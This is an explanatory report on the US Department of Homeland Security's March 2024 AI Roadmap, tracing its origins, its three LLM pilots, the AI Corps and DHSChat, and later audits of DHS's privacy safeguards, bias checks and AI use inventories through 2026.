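# The 2024 DHS Artificial Intelligence Roadmap and Its Three Lines of Effort

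## How the AI Task Force and a presidential order led to the roadmap

The Artificial Intelligence Roadmap is a 24-page plan that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published on 18 March 2024. It covers what DHS planned to do with artificial intelligence (AI) that year, both in its own work and in helping to protect the rest of the country. The plan has three broad goals, which DHS called lines of effort: using AI responsibly in its missions, promoting AI safety and security nationwide, and leading through partnerships. This account of the roadmap's contents is based on DHS's announcement and on journalists, trade publications and lawyers who quoted or summarised the document.

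DHS dates from November 2002 and has about 260,000 employees, most of whom work in its agencies, called components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods at the border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) includes Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which pursues crimes such as smuggling and child exploitation. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for immigration and asylum, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) prepares for and responds to disasters. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure, such as power, water and communications systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. The Science and Technology Directorate does research and testing for all of them.

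### The task force of April 2023

The roadmap grew out of decisions that Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, made in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI. On 27 March he asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council to form two subcommittees on AI strategy, according to DHS's *HSAC Artificial Intelligence Mission Focused Subcommittee Final Report*. One was to study how DHS could use AI, and the other how it could defend against adversaries who used it.

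He did not wait for their advice. In a memorandum of 20 April he created an AI Task Force inside the department, with two co-chairs: Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, and Eric Hysen, the chief information officer. The memorandum gave the group four tasks, which Security Magazine's *New DHS task force will use AI to mitigate threats* (2023) set out in some detail:

- **Trade and supply chains:** use AI to screen cargo and to identify imports that forced labour had produced.
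- **Fentanyl:** use AI to detect shipments of the drug, trace the chemicals that go into it and find the key points in criminal networks.
- **Child sexual exploitation:** add AI to the forensic tools with which investigators find victims and perpetrators online.
- **Critical infrastructure:** assess, with industry and academia, how AI affects the country's ability to keep these systems secure.

Reports of the deadline differ slightly. Edwards (2023), in *Alejandro Mayorkas Launches New DHS AI Task Force & 90-Day Departmentwide Sprint*, wrote that the group had 60 days to deliver a concept of operations (a plan for how it would work) and a progress report. FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* gave 45 days for the concept of operations, including milestones for each task, followed by progress reports every 60 days. FEDagent also reported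 that the task force had a one-year term, which the secretary could extend.

Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023) and MeriTalk both described the 60-day plan as a "roadmap of milestones", which makes it easy to confuse with the roadmap of March 2024. The 60-day plan, due around 19 June 2023, was a timetable for four projects, while the 2024 roadmap covered the whole department.

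By September 2023 the task force had written two department-wide policies, one on buying and using AI and one on face recognition, and Mayorkas had made Hysen the department's first Chief AI Officer, responsible for its use and governance of AI. DHS (2023) announced these steps about six weeks before President Biden issued his executive order on AI. The policy on buying and using AI committed the department to follow Executive Order 13960, a December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in the federal government. One of the advisory council's subcommittees also proposed a central office to promote AI within DHS, as the Potomac Officers Club reported, and the council amended the subcommittee's report to keep humans involved in decisions that use AI.

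### What Executive Order 14110 asked of DHS

President Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave DHS a much wider set of duties than the task force's four projects. Most had deadlines counted in days from the signing, which I used to calculate the dates below.

| Duty of DHS under the order | Time allowed | Date due |
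|---|---|---|
| Speed up visa processing for AI workers, students and researchers, with the State Department | 90 days | 28 January 2024 |
| Publish a guide for foreign AI experts who want to work in the US, and data on how such experts have used the immigration system | 120 days | 27 February 2024 |
| Build the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
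| Complete a pilot (a limited trial) of AI that finds and fixes weaknesses in civilian government software | 180 days, with a report after 270 | 27 April and 26 July 2024 |
| Evaluate how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Set up a programme against AI-related theft of intellectual property | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Review immigration routes for AI experts and start any policy changes needed | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
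| Plan how to encourage other countries to adopt the infrastructure guidelines | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| Establish an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure | None | None |

DHS also had to devise a way to stress-test companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders once the White House science office had set the rules for it. Other agencies had to send DHS assessments of the risks that AI posed to the infrastructure sectors they oversee, first within 90 days and then every year.

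The order also covered the government's own use of AI. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, 150 days to issue guidance requiring a Chief AI Officer at every agency, an AI strategy at the larger ones, and minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. It also discouraged agencies from imposing outright bans on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and urged them to hire AI specialists quickly.

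DHS released its roadmap ten days before the OMB guidance was due on 28 March 2024, so the requirement for a strategy had not yet taken effect. Most of the department's own deadlines under the order had not arrived either. The order gave DHS separate duties with separate dates, and the department itself chose the grouping into three lines of effort. Washington Technology's *DHS unveils new AI roadmap* therefore overstates the connection when it reports that the order "called for" them.

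President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was signed. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The new order instructed two of the president's policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the orders it revoked, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as they saw fit. It did not name the DHS roadmap.

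### The release of 18 March 2024

Mayorkas and Hysen announced the roadmap together. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS unveils 'artificial intelligence roadmap' for testing AI technology's potential* (2024) reproduced much of the announcement, including the official wording of the three lines of effort. Each line of effort had several workstreams, or sets of related tasks.

The first line of effort was to "responsibly leverage AI" in homeland security missions while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It included three pilots, one each at HSI, FEMA and USCIS, of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and draft. The second, on nationwide safety and security, addressed AI both as a danger to networks and infrastructure and as a way to defend them, and gave CISA a large share of the work. In the third, DHS promised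 to build closer ties with companies, universities, state, local and tribal governments, other countries and non-governmental organisations, and to keep the public informed about its use of AI.

Many of the tasks had 2024 targets. That year, DHS wanted to finish an AI "sandbox", a closed environment where staff could experiment with LLMs, and planned to issue CISA guidance on AI security, according to Biometric Update's *DHS maps its goals and next actions for safe AI*. Results from the pilots were due by the end of the year, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. DHS also planned an exercise called HackDHS, in which vetted outside researchers would look for weaknesses in its computer systems.

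At least one commitment ran longer. The Science and Technology Directorate was to build a "federated AI testbed", a shared facility for independent tests of AI systems. Biometric Update gave this a five-year deadline. In the roadmap passage quoted by Federal News Network, however, DHS promised that the initial build would include a first use case, a working test capability and "a five-year execution plan", which does not commit it to finishing within five years.

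### Whose agenda was it?

Biometric Update wrote that the roadmap "closely follows" the executive order, which is a fair description of its work on national safety. CISA was to assess how well AI could detect weaknesses in federal systems and report to the secretary with recommendations, nearly the same as the pilot the order required. CISA's security guidance drew on NIST, as the order's infrastructure guidelines had to, and the AI Safety and Security Board existed only because the president had asked for it. The task force also had an infrastructure task, but it involved only an assessment, not guidelines or a board.

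The department's own uses of AI grew out of work that predates the presidential order. HSI's pilot served investigations of fentanyl and child exploitation, two of the task force's four subjects. CBP's plans to improve the X-ray and other imaging used at border crossings, which Passenger Terminal Today reported alongside the roadmap, relate to the fentanyl and cargo work of April 2023. The order's specific duties for DHS include none of these projects.

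Some items in the roadmap came from neither the task force nor the order. The FEMA pilot helped local governments plan for disasters and the USCIS pilot trained immigration officers, and neither subject was on the task force's list or among the order's instructions to DHS. Offices and agencies submitted dozens of pilot proposals, and Hysen picked the three that he thought would best test LLMs, including these two. The order's general encouragement to experiment with generative AI may have helped. The order assigned work on AI testbeds to other departments, chiefly Energy and Commerce, so the DHS testbed looks like the department's own idea. The AI Corps, a group of about 50 specialists whom DHS began to recruit in early 2024, fits the order's call for rapid hiring.

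DHS linked the task force and the presidential order in its own accounts. Its fiscal year 2025 budget request included a $5 million change for AI adoption. The Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)* quotes text from the request that justifies the money by citing the order, the coming OMB guidance and the task force's charter. When the order was revoked in January 2025, much of the safety work lost its presidential mandate, but the projects that began with Mayorkas's memorandum had never depended on that mandate.

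### First reactions

In their opening letter, Mayorkas and Hysen called the roadmap the "most detailed AI plan put forward by a federal ...". Biometric Update neither confirmed nor disputed this ("That may be"). Few other agencies may have had comparable plans yet, since the deadline for OMB's guidance on agency strategies was still ten days away. The department had already published on AI before the roadmap, as the advisory council's report mentions a publication from December 2020.

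Biometric Update gave the roadmap a mixed but friendly review. It said the document covered most of what any organisation should do to use AI responsibly. It called many of the points "just commonsense" but did not mean this as a criticism, because few organisations had yet taken such steps. Its main doubt was whether Congress would keep funding it. It also described the goal of eradicating child sexual abuse material as a surprise, although the subject had been on the task force's list for eleven months.

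In *U.S. Department of Homeland Security publishes its AI roadmap*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins described "an aggressive set of goals", several due by the end of 2024. But it told clients that the plan might mean very little for them, because nobody could tell how quickly or how publicly DHS would use AI.

The day after the release, Mayorkas told an Axios conference that there was no domain of the department that "could not use AI", provided it learned to do so responsibly. Civil-liberties writers were skeptical. Reason's *Be Wary of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Ambitions* quoted the remark and advised readers not to count on the department learning to use AI responsibly. In Just Security, Faiza Patel and Spencer Reynolds of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that the "flurry of announcements" made AI sound new to DHS, when the department had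 relied on algorithms for years and struggled to keep track of them.

### The complaint about the border

The best-known congressional criticism came before the roadmap and concerned the task force. On 15 May 2023 Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, wrote to Mayorkas in a letter that the House Oversight Committee (2023) published. She supported the task force's aim but complained that it ignored border security. By the figure she cited, more than 2.76 million people had crossed the south-west border illegally in fiscal year 2022, yet the memorandum's four tasks did not contain the words "border security", "illegal immigration" or "border patrol agents". She also argued that the task force would further fragment federal AI policy. She listed three separate initiatives from elsewhere in the executive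 branch and called for a unified approach that would complement NIST's framework.

Her first point was accurate about the wording but less so about the substance. Officers do much of their cargo screening and fentanyl searching at the border, and the Washington Examiner's *Mayorkas deploys artificial intelligence to assist with border security* (2023) had presented the task force as border work. The memorandum did leave out the movement of people, which was her real subject.

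The roadmap only partly met her request. GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Roadmap Outlines Trustworthy Development Plan* reported that Mayorkas said at the time of its release that AI was helping officers spot anomalies in trucks and cars that could point to hidden people, drugs or chemicals. The USCIS pilot trained the officers who interview refugees and asylum seekers. Both uses relate to migration, but at official crossings and in interview rooms. The reported plans included little to help Border Patrol agents between the crossings.

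She got more of what she wanted on fragmentation, but because of the executive order. The order set up a White House council to coordinate AI policy across agencies and required DHS to build NIST's framework into its infrastructure guidelines. The roadmap's national safety work came from these provisions. This common structure lost its legal basis when the order was revoked in January 2025.

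## The three pilots, the testing facilities and the AI Corps

DHS promised results from the three pilots by the end of 2024, the clearest deadline in the roadmap, and met it by publishing its findings on 30 October, the first anniversary of the executive order. GovCIO Media quoted Mayorkas as wanting the pilots to show that AI could advance the department's work "not just incrementally, but significantly". The findings, as the trade press reported them, contained no figures, so it is hard to judge whether the pilots met that standard.

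### What the pilots cost and who supplied them

Reports disagree on the pilots' budget. McKay's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* describes "three $5 million AI pilot programs", or $15 million in total. FEDagent reported about $5 million for all three projects together. The Hill's *DHS to test AI for immigration officer training, disaster planning* cited the New York Times for the same figure, but gave it as the cost of "the pilot program", in the singular. A total of $5 million is the better reading, because the Times had spoken to Mayorkas and Hysen and McKay's wording looks like a shortened way of reporting the same figure.

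DHS worked with three LLM makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) and used cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. FEDagent and The Hill listed these companies for the programme as a whole and did not say which pilots each was involved in. Meta was probably involved in the HSI pilot, which used open-source models that an organisation can download and run on machines it controls. Of the three model makers, only Meta then released its leading models this way.

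### Searching case reports at HSI

An HSI investigator looking for a link between two cases may have to search through many reports. The pilot used an LLM to summarise those reports and pick out key words and phrases across documents. Unlike an ordinary keyword search, an LLM can match passages by meaning, so a query about a drug might turn up a report that uses only its street name. DHS hoped the pilot would speed up its fentanyl and child exploitation cases.

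The department's October announcement was more modest. Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024) quoted its finding that open-source models "provided the flexibility necessary to experiment and measure effectiveness". This finding concerns how to test the tool and does not show whether investigators found more, or found it faster. HSI planned to keep testing and improving the models, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*.

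David Larrimore, who headed the department's technology office, was blunter a few weeks later. He told a conference that the hardest part of the pilots was recognising the state of the department's data: "not to use the term garbage but it was garbage" (MeriTalk, 2024). Staff had to work hard to get it into a form that the LLMs could use. He was talking about the pilots in general, but the problem matters most at HSI, where the tool worked directly on the department's own reports. A summary that drops or invents a name can send an investigation in the wrong direction. It would be useful to know how many summaries contained errors and how many relevant reports the search missed, but DHS's reported findings included neither figure.

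By January 2025, DHS was also crediting the search tool with helping to detect fentanyl networks and advance child exploitation investigations, according to FedScoop's *DHS reveals new artificial intelligence playbook*. FedScoop attributed the claim to the agency and gave no number of cases. Without a number, or a comparison with investigators who lacked the tool, nobody outside the department can tell whether HSI would have found those networks anyway.

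### Practice interviews at USCIS

In the USCIS pilot, trainee officers practiced interviewing refugees and asylum seekers by questioning an LLM that played the applicant. In these interviews, officers have to draw out a complicated and often painful account, frequently through an interpreter. They get better with practice, but this normally requires a second person to play the applicant.

In March 2024 DHS described a broader tool, an interactive application that would write training materials to suit each trainee and supply the law relevant to the job. The department hoped that officers would understand and remember more, make more accurate decisions and need less retraining. By the second half of the year, officials were mainly talking about the simulated interview.

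Michael Boyce, who ran the department's new AI Corps, saw an advantage in LLMs' tendency to "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. "I also want them to hallucinate," he told a conference in July, according to Washington Technology, because real interviews are full of confusion and details that do not line up. Boyce knew such interviews from his four years as a refugee officer. But a real applicant's account may be inconsistent because of trauma, a poor interpreter or a lie, and part of an officer's skill lies in telling these apart. A chatbot's errors have none of these causes, so a trainee could learn to draw conclusions from meaningless inconsistencies.

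Officers who took part in this pilot gave positive feedback, particularly on how usable and accessible the tool was, and DHS began to look at other kinds of training where it might help. At the conference MeriTalk covered, an IBM executive called the pilot "probably by far the most successful" of the three, and Larrimore agreed.

Officers can judge well whether a tool is easy to use, which matters because staff tend to abandon awkward software, but they are much less able to judge whether it made them better interviewers. A trainee who fails to ask an important question usually does not know that it was missing. USCIS could have had experienced officers grade practice interviews without knowing which trainees had used the chatbot, then repeated the exercise some months later to see what the trainees had retained. No such comparison appears in the published accounts of the pilot. Even that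 would not have shown whether officers' decisions became more accurate, which would take a review of real cases.

On the day DHS announced the three projects, Emily (2024) argued in *US DHS attempts to use "AI"*, an issue of the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that synthetic text was not appropriate for any of them. The objection is strongest for the HSI summaries, where investigators depend on the text being true, and weaker for the practice interviews, where the applicant is fictional and no real person's claim depends on the answers.

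### Disaster plans at FEMA, from promise to lesson

The FEMA pilot is the easiest to trace from start to finish because the agency published a short description of it, *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*. The pilot concerned hazard mitigation plans, in which a community sets out the disasters it faces and how it intends to limit the damage. A local government needs an approved plan to be eligible for certain FEMA grants. Two of these grant programmes together allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, so a town that cannot manage the paperwork can miss out on a lot of money. DHS promised that AI would help more communities become able to apply.

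FEMA recruited communities in two of its regions, one covering New York, New Jersey and the US territories in the Caribbean, the other Texas and four neighbouring states. It wanted varied communities at different stages of planning. Local staff first took online training in what generative AI could and could not do and in how to write prompts. They then used PARC and other approved tools to draft parts of their plans. The tools drew on FEMA's public documents and existing plans, and the communities added data about their own population and environment. People checked the output. FEMA hoped that the time saved on drafting would go into consulting the public and choosing what to build or reinforce.

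For the promise to come true, the tool had to shorten the drafting, the drafts had to meet FEMA's requirements, and communities that previously had no approved plan had to get one and then apply for grants. These steps can be measured, in order, by staff hours, the share of drafts that pass at the first review, new approvals, and new applications.

The October finding covered none of them. DHS reported that improving users' understanding of AI, and hearing from them directly, was "an important first step to integrating GenAI into any existing process". FedScoop concluded that FEMA still appeared to be in a preliminary phase. That seems fair, and seven months was probably too short to see many approvals, let alone grants. But DHS should have been able to measure drafting time and check whether the drafts were specific to each place, because a tool that learns from existing plans can easily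 produce a generic one.

DHS (2025) included this lesson in its *Generative AI Public Sector Playbook*, a guide for federal, state and local officials released on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before the change of administration. Two of the playbook's seven steps, training employees and seeking user feedback throughout a project, closely match FEMA's experience. The other five are choosing uses that serve the agency's mission, winning support from senior leaders and setting up governance, taking stock of existing tools, using AI responsibly, and measuring progress. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* described it as the follow-up to the roadmap's promise to learn from the pilots.

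DHS warned that agencies may find certain AI systems expensive to use through their existing cloud contracts, and said that open-weight models (those whose trained parameters the developer publishes) may cost less. Law enforcement agencies may also need models that can run in secure environments. Both points help explain HSI's choice of model. DHS also advised others to track their projects with key performance indicators, though its own October findings, as reported, had not shown it doing so.

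### The sandbox and the testbed

The roadmap also promised two facilities for testing AI more generally, the LLM sandbox and the federated testbed. The sandbox, due in 2024, was needed because employees had no way to test LLMs on internal documents using commercial tools. Since 2023 the department had let them use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only with public information.

The testbed was the larger project. "Federated" normally means that several sites share methods and results while each keeps control of its own equipment and data, which would suit a department made up of separate agencies. It could have filled the main gap in the pilots by letting testers who had not built the HSI search tool measure its error rate. Even if the reported five years were a deadline for finishing it, the testbed would not be due until 2029.

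It is unclear what became of either facility. Washington Technology and FedScoop did not mention them in their reports on the October 2024 update, but those were short articles about the pilots and the hiring, so the omission is not evidence that DHS dropped the facilities. In December 2024 the department opened a secure chatbot for non-public data, which met part of the need for a sandbox, but no report identifies the chatbot and the sandbox as the same project.

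### Hiring the AI Corps

DHS began recruiting for the AI Corps in February 2024 at an event in Mountain View, California, near Google's headquarters. More than 2,000 people had applied by March, and the total eventually passed 14,000, many of them from large technology companies, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* (2026).

DHS announced the first 10 AI Corps members on 25 June. They included the founder of several healthcare start-ups and a former Google product manager who had worked on election misinformation at YouTube. According to the department's biographies, though, eight of the 10 had already worked in or for government, at places such as the Library of Congress, the Naval Observatory and the Department of Defense. The department named Boyce as director at the same time. He had helped write the part of the executive order on the government's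 own use of generative AI.

FedScoop's *DHS picks OMB official to lead its new AI Corps* reported that the Corps belonged to the office of the chief information officer. Hysen modelled it on the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists where both he and Boyce had worked. Boyce explained the structure in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building Government's Largest Civilian AI Team*, a podcast interview from late 2024. About half the staff were to work inside the components in groups of two to five, each on one priority project. Roughly a fifth would handle policy, oversight and other department-wide needs for adopting AI. The rest formed an "incubator" that built its own products and could take risks that a busy operational office could not. Boyce also thought that a team that built nothing itself had little standing to advise others.

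By 30 October the Corps had 31 members, some of whom had helped HSI build its search tool. In mid-December Mayorkas put the number at 39, with another six or eight in the hiring process. Even counting them, the department was just short of its target of 50 with two weeks of the year left. FedScoop later reported that the Corps had 50 positions at its height and was said to have been the largest dedicated AI team in the federal government.

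### DHSChat

The product that reached the most employees was DHSChat, an internal chatbot separate from the three pilots. The department launched it on 17 December 2024 for the roughly 19,000 people at its headquarters and selected users in ten of its agencies. Mayorkas credited the AI Corps with getting it built quickly.

Boyce (2024), in *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, listed DHSChat's uses as summarising documents, writing computer code and speeding up repetitive work such as data entry. It relied on the same kind of technology as commercial chatbots but ran in a secure environment, so staff could give it non-public information. Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024) reported that the department intended to keep out Social Security numbers, medical records, personal information about refugees and asylum seekers, classified material and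 the more sensitive details of critical infrastructure. Axios also described DHSChat as a way for staff to find agency information, whereas Boyce only hoped that employees might in future be able to query a secure store of the department's policies and data.

Mayorkas told Axios that he expected to find flaws and that "humility is required". He also hoped that the next administration would keep the AI projects going, and DHSChat did continue. By June 2025 everyone in the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, had access to it, according to *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025). It spread partly because a DHS policy had ended the use of commercial tools such as ChatGPT for Coast Guard work, which left members with DHSChat and two military chatbots. The department had thus reversed its 2023 decision to allow the commercial products but kept DHSChat, which the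 AI Corps had built.

### The departures of 2025 and the reported end of the Corps

The people who had led this work left while their chatbot was still in use. Hysen departed in January 2025. Larrimore took over as chief AI officer while remaining head of technology, overseeing about 150 employees and contractors, but by April he was leaving too, Nextgov/FCW (2025) reported. Chris Kraft, who had helped set up the AI Corps and later led it, served as acting chief technology officer before moving to the Secret Service, another DHS component. He formally became its chief information officer in December 2025.

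It is unclear whether the Corps still exists. In March 2026 FedScoop wrote that "reports suggest" it had disbanded and that its remaining members had moved to other posts. FedScoop did not name the reports, and DHS did not answer its questions. BABL AI, a consultancy that audits AI systems, went slightly further in a March 2026 update to *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (Werner, 2024), describing the Corps as "effectively" disbanded as a central unit. BABL AI also relied on unnamed reports and acknowledged that DHS had not confirmed a formal end to the programme.

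The FedScoop report and the BABL AI update are probably not independent, since both give a figure of about 12,000 departures from DHS since the start of 2026 and link the story to the same Secret Service project. The claim is plausible, because FedScoop also found from federal workforce data that the department had lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months. But neither DHS nor a named member of the team has confirmed it.

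The idea of the AI Corps outlasted the original team. In early 2026, Kraft began recruiting a group of AI specialists for the Secret Service, starting with 10, and told FedScoop that the AI Corps was "a great model" for it. Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency* (2026) quoted him on the value of having such experts as federal employees "instead of just contracting for that capability". The AI Corps had sent small teams from headquarters into the components, where they arrived as outsiders. Kraft's specialists instead belong to the agency they serve, which he thinks will keep them closer to its work.

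## The promises on privacy and civil rights, and what auditors found

In the roadmap, DHS also promised to test its AI systems, keep them free of inappropriate bias, protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and be open with the public. Biometric Update's *DHS unveils playbook for deployment of AI by the public sector* described these promises as a central purpose of the document. They had no natural end date, so most of the evidence on whether DHS kept them comes from auditors and from the lists of AI uses that the department has to publish.

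### The rules and the offices behind them

Much of this was already DHS policy. In June 2023, Hysen told a Senate subcommittee that there was a real risk of "unintended disparate impact from our use of AI", meaning harm that falls more heavily on one group, as HSToday reported. Two months later, in its policy on buying and using AI, the department promised not to use the technology to "improperly profile, target or to discriminate against" people because of characteristics such as race, gender or ethnicity, according to Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023). DHS announced a face recognition policy at the same time that required it to test for bias and let people opt out of some uses.

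Two offices had the main job of protecting the public:

- **The Privacy Office** reviews privacy impact assessments, which explain how a system will handle personal information. It also carries out privacy compliance reviews, which check whether a programme follows the rules.
- **The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL)** advises on discrimination and other threats to people's rights.

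Both offices and the chief information officer had to review new uses of face recognition. Hysen was both chief information officer and Chief AI Officer in 2024, so the same official was responsible for promoting AI and supervising it.

The public's main source of information was the AI use case inventory, which DHS has kept since 2022 under the 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI.

### What GAO found

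The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found problems with these inventories before the roadmap came out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 civilian agencies. Twenty had reported AI uses, but only five had given full information on every use. DHS, which was not among the five, agreed to complete its inventory. It sent GAO a newer version in March 2024, the month of the roadmap, but GAO found that gaps remained.

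A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in February 2024, covered only cybersecurity. The DHS inventory listed two cybersecurity uses of AI, and officials admitted that one was not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) identified it as Automated Scoring and Feedback, a tool that models cyber threats. DHS had a process for reviewing inventory entries, but nobody confirmed that they were AI.

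The other tool finds personal information in the threat reports that outside partners send to CISA, so that the agency does not share it unnecessarily. GAO compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 recommended practices. The agency fully met four and partly met five. It did not meet the other two, which were to document where the tool's data came from and to assess whether the data were reliable.

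DHS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations and had carried them out by January 2025. Each component now has someone responsible for the accuracy of its inventory entries, and CISA tracks how often the tool wrongly flags text as personal information. This is good evidence that DHS can fix problems when auditors are specific. But seven of the eight recommendations concerned this single CISA tool, which is meant to protect privacy and has little to do with decisions about whom to stop or arrest.

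A GAO audit, covered in Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance*, examined practices closer to those decisions. DHS law enforcement agencies used more than 20 kinds of surveillance technology in public places, and their privacy rules varied widely. CBP's policies for visible body cameras included all six protections GAO looked for, while its policies for pole cameras included none. Agencies could ask CRCL about bias but did not have to. DHS was writing procedures to check AI for bias, but had no plans to do the same for other surveillance technology because nothing required it to. Mislabelling an AI tool as another kind of technology could therefore mean that nobody checks it for bias.

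### The Inspector General's 20 recommendations

The DHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, carried out a much broader audit. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the report to 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump revoked the executive order.

The Inspector General credited DHS with appointing a Chief AI Officer and issuing AI policies, but found that it had never written a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. That strategy dates from 2020 and is separate from the 2024 roadmap, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*. The finding therefore shows that DHS did not properly follow through on an earlier set of department-wide AI goals, but not that the roadmap lacked a plan. The AI Task Force was supposed to update the strategy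 but had not finished.

According to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the Privacy Office had no formal process for deciding which compliance reviews to do or for tracking whether staff completed them. An internal check in 2024 found several unfinished reviews, including some of generative AI tools. Ten months after the roadmap, CRCL, the office responsible for civil rights, had drafted a framework for assessing AI's risks to those rights but had not finalised it, so it had no agreed method for judging whether an AI system was biased. It also had no formal process for monitoring systems already in use. The Inspector General blamed a shortage of resources.

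The inventory was also incomplete. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that DHS documented 13 uses at least a year late. Later press reports describe another finding, that DHS left 66 uses out of its public reporting, including ICE's face recognition system.

DHS agreed with the Inspector General's findings. The recommendations included finalising the civil rights framework, tracking privacy reviews and giving the oversight offices enough resources.

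### Critics of the roadmap and critics of DHS's AI

Reason and the Brennan Center writers responded to DHS's AI announcements of early 2024, but much of the civil-liberties criticism from this period was about AI the department already used. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained four months before the roadmap. In its *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023), senior counsel Ben Winters called the late and incomplete disclosure "concerning" and said inventories were only as valuable as agencies' compliance with them.

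The immigrant-rights groups Just Futures Law and Mijente began studying DHS's AI in early 2024 and published a report, *Automating Deportation*, that year. Shah (2025), a co-founder of Just Futures Law, wrote in *Five Findings from an Analysis* that the groups had acted out of concern about how little the public could learn. This concern would apply even if DHS had never published a roadmap.

DHS responded to the complaint about secrecy. Its December 2024 inventory listed 158 active uses of AI, up from 67 in the 2023 version, which Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called "a significant achievement". Some of the increase probably came from fuller reporting rather than new AI. The inventory also covered compliance with the safeguards that OMB had required since March 2024 for AI affecting rights or safety. DHS (2024) said that where those rules differed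 from its own, it had met the higher standard. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* praised the "valuable transparency" of the inventories from 2022 to 2024, but said they also showed DHS expanding its surveillance.

### The 2025 inventory

DHS published its next inventory on 28 January 2026. It listed 238 uses of AI, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). CBP had 49 of the law enforcement uses and ICE had 29. ICE's total across all categories had nearly doubled in a year, to 51.

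By then the Trump administration had replaced OMB's 2024 rules with similar ones. Under these, a use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Uses involving law enforcement or biometrics (measurements of the body, such as faces and fingerprints) are presumed to be high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular use is not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gave the breakdown for active uses, which total 205, so the 238 probably includes some inactive ones.

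| How DHS classified the use | Active uses | Must it meet OMB's minimum safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 51 | Yes |
| Presumed high-impact, but DHS decided otherwise | 46 | No |
| Not high-impact | 108 | No |

DHS thus exempted almost as many uses as it accepted as high-impact. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place or stop using the system.

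In May 2025, ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Eight months later, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans, and had not set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported that in an update dated 12 June 2026, ICE stated that its monitoring was sufficient but gave no results or error rates. ICE also said that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. ICE officers therefore depend on CBP to know how often the app is wrong, and the public cannot find that information in the inventory.

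DHS posted that update in July, three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, and described several other changes:

- CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the details of the app's safeguards.
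- ICE moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status, which can exempt a tool from the safeguards. It too deleted the safeguard details.
- ICE revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that DHS deserved credit for revisiting the inventory and called the full translation entry "what a good disclosure looks like". But he said of the traveller app that CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". The safeguards may still be in place despite the two deletions, but outsiders can no longer check whether they are.

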